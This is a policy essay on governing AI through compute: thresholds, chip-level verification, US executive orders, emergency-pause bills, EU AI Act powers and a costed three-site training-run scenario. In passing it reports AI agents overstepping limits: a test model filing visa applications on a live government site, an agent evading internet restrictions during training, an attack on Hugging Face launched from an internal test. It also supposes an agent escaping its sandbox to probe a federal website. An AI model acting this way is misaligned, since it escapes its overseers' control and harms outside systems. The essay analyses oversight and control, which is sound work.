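*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect it, its owner can deny it to others, its quantity can be measured, and very few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. A government that controls computing could see who is building which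 AI systems, steer resources towards work it favours, or enforce rules. The paper also warns that careless use of this control could harm privacy and concentrate power.

Another advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a run's training compute before it starts, whereas dangerous abilities can't be tested until there is a model. But compute measures only what goes into a model. A model that predicts the weather could use as much compute as one that writes attack software, so a threshold is better for deciding whom to question than for deciding what to ban.

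### Checking what the chips did

An inspector can count the accelerators in a building without learning whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. Software built into each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep records of the run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of the training to see whether they produced the weights in the snapshots. Governments would also track sales of accelerators so that nobody could assemble a large unregistered stock.

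Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered accelerators and a forbidden run uses 8,000 of them. If an inspector picks 50 at random, the chance of missing the run is 0.92^50, or about 1.5 per cent. The calculation fails if the 8,000 are not on the register, so Shavit's plan depends on tracking chip sales.

A later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check for violations, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. If one approach failed, another might still catch a violation. However, the paper reports that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices. That is a bigger obstacle between rival states than within one country, where a government can send inspectors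 and punish false statements.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license organisations to assess how well the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. The assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and would examine a company's tests, safeguards and governance. Their assessments could reveal a dangerous model that a chip count would miss, but would not show whether the company had declared every run. A government that wants to enforce a limit on training therefore needs both assessments and chip counts.

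### What the federal government asks of developers

President Trump's main order on the subject treats government systems and private models differently. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CNSS, the defence department and CISA 30 days to act on the defence of government systems. CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days later.

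The order sets up a voluntary framework for private models. The NSA's director uses a classified test of cyber capabilities, not training compute, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Most of the training is over by then. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, though it doesn't prevent Congress from creating one.

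The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but a company that doesn't hire an auditor would not be breaking the law.

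Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI and recommend policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The force had 120 days to make its recommendations from the adoption of its charter on 15 October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so they are due on 12 February 2027.

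The Force has nevertheless spoken to developers as if it could command them. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. In response, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the Force declared that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated". But the incident-handling practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the Force's first formal meeting were voluntary.

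Clayton has said the Force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches, which implies that no general federal duty exists yet. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects that the Force lacks authorisation from Congress. She is right that the Force cannot bind a private company, though companies that want federal contracts may find its requests hard to refuse. The Force's position resembles that of the coordinator who tried to manage military code-breaking from 1946, except that the Force's chairman also runs the intelligence community.

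The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes. Prosecutors can act when someone uses AI to break an existing law, but they have no general power to inspect a lawful training run just because it is large.

### Pauses that companies chose themselves

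The clearest examples of stopping AI training in 2026 came from the developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause in August on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and says that the company kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training had evaded a restriction on internet access. This pause covered other training, evaluation and use with tools for the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for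 several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that a large developer can stop work quickly and restart it later, but weak evidence that developers would stop whenever a government thought they should. Each company decided for itself what to stop, how long to wait and what would justify a restart. A company under more financial pressure, or one that disagreed about the danger, could have carried on.

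### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

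The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, either through the provider's ordinary interface or with deeper access that includes the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

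Most of these powers concern access to the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission therefore has no clear power to stop a training run in progress, least of all in an American data centre. It can warn developers that they may not be able to sell the resulting model in Europe. Such a warning has little effect on a defence department, though it matters a great deal to a company with European customers.

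### Which existing powers reach which machines

The American government can use its powers as an owner or customer to control what runs on its own machines. These are often more useful than security powers, because a security order has to protect an information system. If a new model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, it might endanger the public without endangering the computer it runs on. CISA would then have no obvious ground for a directive, but the energy secretary could still withdraw the model's computing time at a laboratory.

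The case for a security order is stronger if the model itself attacks computers. An agent in training that probes a federal network is a threat to that network, even if no one intended the probing. CISA could then order civilian agencies to isolate the machines running the agent, and the National Manager could do the same for national security systems.

| What the government wants | On machines it owns or rents | On private machines with no government work |
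|---|---|---|
| A report that a large run is under way | Existing power, through departmental instructions and contracts | Limited existing powers; regular federal reports probably need a new law |
| An inspection | Existing power for an owned machine; a rented one depends on the contract | The company's consent or, with evidence of a crime, a search warrant; routine inspection needs a new law |
| A pause | Existing power of the department that supplies the time | A new law, except in narrow cases |

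Reporting is the least difficult of the three on private machines. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but a President could try this again while the Act remains in force. Some states also require reports. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists California's law, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. A regulator who receives only incident reports will not learn about runs that go smoothly.

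The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls therefore give the government power over private AI, but they govern who may receive a technology. Using them to stop an American company from training a model at home for its own use would extend them well beyond that role.

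### The bills that would reach private machines

Two U.S. House bills introduced on 23 July would create emergency powers, but neither had become law by early December. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security issue orders through CISA, while the FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Commerce Department. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic has drafted a third version, under which only Commerce could ask for a halt and a federal court would decide.

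| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal judges, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | A serious incident has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| What an order can stop | Use of and access to a model, or the whole system | Development, deployment or internal use | Release or continued operation |
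| Duration | No fixed limit | About 45 days at first, then up to 90, renewable | Not reported |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the more complete procedure for carrying out an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence, and report to Congress. A company that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

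However, the bill might not reach a training run. It covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model still in training cannot have earned that. A covered incident must also happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The bill lets the department revise the definition of a covered company every year, but not the definition of a covered incident.

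The FRONTIER Act fits training better because it applies once a developer has started to train a model above 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, gives the time limits.

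Other proposals are broader. A draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

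The November elections improved these bills' chances, but the President can still veto them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. He thinks it possible to get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin thinks kill switches and compulsory incident reports might attract such majorities. Representative Ted Lieu, the kill switch bill's sponsor, wants to pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January.

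### One training run on three sites

To see how these powers would combine, suppose an AI developer and two government departments train a model together on 20,000 accelerators. The Energy Department supplies 8,000 at an unclassified, contractor-run laboratory. The Defence Department rents 4,000 in a cloud company's region for defence work. The developer owns the other 8,000, in a private data centre. Suppose too, generously, that the connections between the sites are fast enough to keep all the accelerators busy.

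If each accelerator has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it, the formula for training compute gives 8 × 10^18 operations per second for the whole run. At that rate, the run reaches 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The table shows what happens if the government stops some sites from the start and the others continue.

| Sites still running | Accelerators | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
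|---|---|---|
| All three | 20,000 | 145 |
| Laboratory and private data centre | 16,000 | 181 |
| Defence cloud and private data centre | 12,000 | 241 |
| Private data centre alone | 8,000 | 362 |

Existing law lets the government stop contributing to the run but not end it. The government could withdraw both the laboratory and the defence cloud, but the run would still finish, taking two and a half times as long. The developer could also rent replacements if a cloud provider had 12,000 accelerators available. At $2 per accelerator-hour, they would cost $576,000 a day, which a large AI company could easily afford.

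Suppose that on the sixtieth day an agent running on the unfinished model escapes its test environment and starts probing a federal website. Officials want 72 hours to find out how it happened, and they need a different instrument at each site.

| Site | Instrument | Who receives it | Proof of compliance | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | CISA emergency directive, or the energy secretary's own instruction | The Energy Department, which instructs the contractor | Job logs, network records and a visit by department staff | To CISA or the White House against a directive; to the secretary against his instruction |
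| Defence cloud | Cyber Defense Command order, with an instruction under the contract | The defence agency that rents the machines, which instructs the company | The company's usage records, compared with its bill | By the agency to the defence secretary; by the company through a contract claim |
| Private data centre | A request today; an emergency order if Congress passes a suitable law | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show; audits and inspections under a new law | None needed against a request; reconsideration and a court under a new law |

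For the private site, the best parts of the two House bills complement each other. The FRONTIER Act would cover the training, and the AI Kill Switch Act would provide a way to check compliance and hear objections. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the petition is pending. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A 72-hour pause could therefore end several days before the secretary replied, though the petition would still be useful against a longer order. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the court could rule on whether the government had acted lawfully.

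CISA must use the least intrusive means, so it would first have to consider measures milder than a pause. Disconnecting the laboratory's machines from the internet might stop the probing, but it would also cut that site off from the other two and interrupt the shared training run. A filter that allowed traffic only between the three sites would be less disruptive, but engineers might not trust it to contain an agent that had just escaped other restrictions.

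The orders also have to cover the model as well as the machines, or the developer could copy the latest checkpoint from the laboratory to its own data centre and continue training there. The Energy Department and the defence department could ban such transfers in their agreements before the run started, since it would be too late to negotiate a ban on the sixtieth day.

Checking that the accelerators have stopped is fairly easy. With their servers and cooling, 8,000 of them might draw about 11 megawatts, so an electricity meter would show a sharp fall. The meter would not show whether the developer had moved the work to rented machines elsewhere. To check for that, an inspector could compare the checkpoints from just before and just after the pause. If the weights had changed, somebody had continued the training.

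No official below the President could order all three steps. The Super Intelligence Force could draft a common timetable and ask everyone to follow it, which might well be enough for three days. If the developer refused, the 12,000 government-supplied accelerators would be idle while the other 8,000 kept running.

### What a 72-hour pause costs

At $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping all 20,000 accelerators for 72 hours costs $2.88 million. The laboratory and the private data centre account for $1.15 million each and the defence cloud for $580,000. The full run uses about 69 million accelerator-hours, which cost $139 million, so the pause adds roughly 2 per cent.

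The price leaves out wages, missed deadlines and any advantage that a competitor gains. But part of it is not a real loss, because the machines could do other work during the pause. Idle time at the private site is worth $384,000 a day, compared with a penalty of up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. A penalty that large should persuade most companies to obey, although one that believed it was days from a breakthrough might still hesitate.

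It is hard to decide who should compensate the developer if the alarm turns out to be false. The government would absorb the cost at its own sites, while neither House bill appears to promise compensation for the private site. Compensation would make the orders fairer and officials more careful, but a company whose own model caused the alarm has a weak claim to be paid for the investigation.

### Better algorithms

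Critics of compute thresholds argue that developers will soon need much less compute to build an equally capable model. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for two years, a run that now needs 10^26 operations would need 1.25 × 10^25. The 20,000 accelerators could finish that run in 18 days for about $17 million.

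A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction brings in more developers, including some with small budgets and harmless models. The FRONTIER Act, however, lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so the law would miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improved. This restriction is presumably meant to protect small companies from gradually expanding regulation. The bill's separate tests of revenue and spending already give them some protection from the heavier duties, so officials should be able to move the compute threshold in either direction.

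Defenders of thresholds also reply that the companies with the most computing power use better algorithms too, so the largest runs will usually reach a new ability first. This is plausible and gives the government some warning, but it does not help with smaller developers who reach the same ability a year or two later.

### Runs spread over several sites

A developer could also divide a run among sites that each look unremarkable. In the invented case, the laboratory and the private data centre each contribute 4 × 10^25 operations and the defence cloud 2 × 10^25. A rule that applied a threshold of 10^26 to each building would not cover the run.

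Slow connections used to make it inefficient to split a training run across separate groups of machines, but engineers are reducing the problem. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) describes training language models this way with about 500 times less communication than usual and no loss of quality. The models were small, so the experiment does not show that the method suits the largest runs.

The remedy is to count compute by model and to make the developer responsible for the total. The two House bills already define their thresholds this way. A developer that hid some of its sites would have to conceal their electricity use, their staff, and the purchase or rental of thousands of accelerators. Cloud companies could reveal much of this if the law required them to report very large customers. Sites abroad are harder to check because an American inspector needs the host government's permission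 to enter.

### Capability gained after training

Developers can make a model much more capable after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or fine-tuning it for a task. Most of them improved performance by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. For a training run of 10^26 operations, 1 per cent would take the 20,000 accelerators about 35 hours.

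The FRONTIER Act counts later training towards the total, which only partly answers this objection. This keeps a model covered once it has passed the threshold, but it does not count tools or the extra time a model may spend on each problem. A rule about training also would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an evaluation. A power to suspend internal use would have been more relevant.

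The objection is hardest to answer when a developer has published its model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines, and an order to the developer cannot recall those copies. The Office of Rep. Lieu acknowledges that the AI Kill Switch Act, as it stands, would not affect such models. Central direction of computing therefore works best before a developer releases the weights, so a government that relies on it has to decide early.

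### Political misuse

If the government can stop an AI company's training, it could use that power to punish companies that the President dislikes. This is a serious objection, since a federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. An official could also pause one developer's run to help a competitor, and could keep much of the evidence secret.

Anthropic's proposal, which leaves the decision to judges, offers the most protection. Critics think the proposal is too narrow, and Anthropic has an interest in making halts rare. A court may also need days to understand a technical danger that could spread in hours. A compromise based on the rule for emergency surveillance could let an official order a pause immediately, but require the official to give written reasons and persuade a court within a week to extend it.

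The FRONTIER Act's provisional order lasts forty-five days, which is much longer than that. It would take up almost a third of the hypothetical run, and a smaller company might lose its investors in that time even if it later won in court. A shorter first period would give officials enough time to investigate but much less power to punish.

### Losing ground to competitors

Opponents of binding rules argue that pauses would let other countries, especially China, overtake American developers. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump regards the AI industry as essential to global competition and the stock market. An American order cannot stop a training run in China, so a pause would delay only the American side.

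Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act reply that control makes faster progress possible. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. He expects customers to trust developers who can shut their systems down. This is a good argument for requiring companies to be able to stop a model, but a weaker one for letting officials stop models often, because customers would not choose a supplier whose service the government kept interrupting.

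The ground a developer loses depends mainly on the length of the pause. A three-day pause adds 2 per cent to a 145-day run, and OpenAI chose to stop some of its training for much longer in August. A 90-day order would add 62 per cent, and the government could renew it. A delay that long might decide who finishes first in a close race, so an official who wants 90 days should have to show much stronger evidence of danger than one who wants three.
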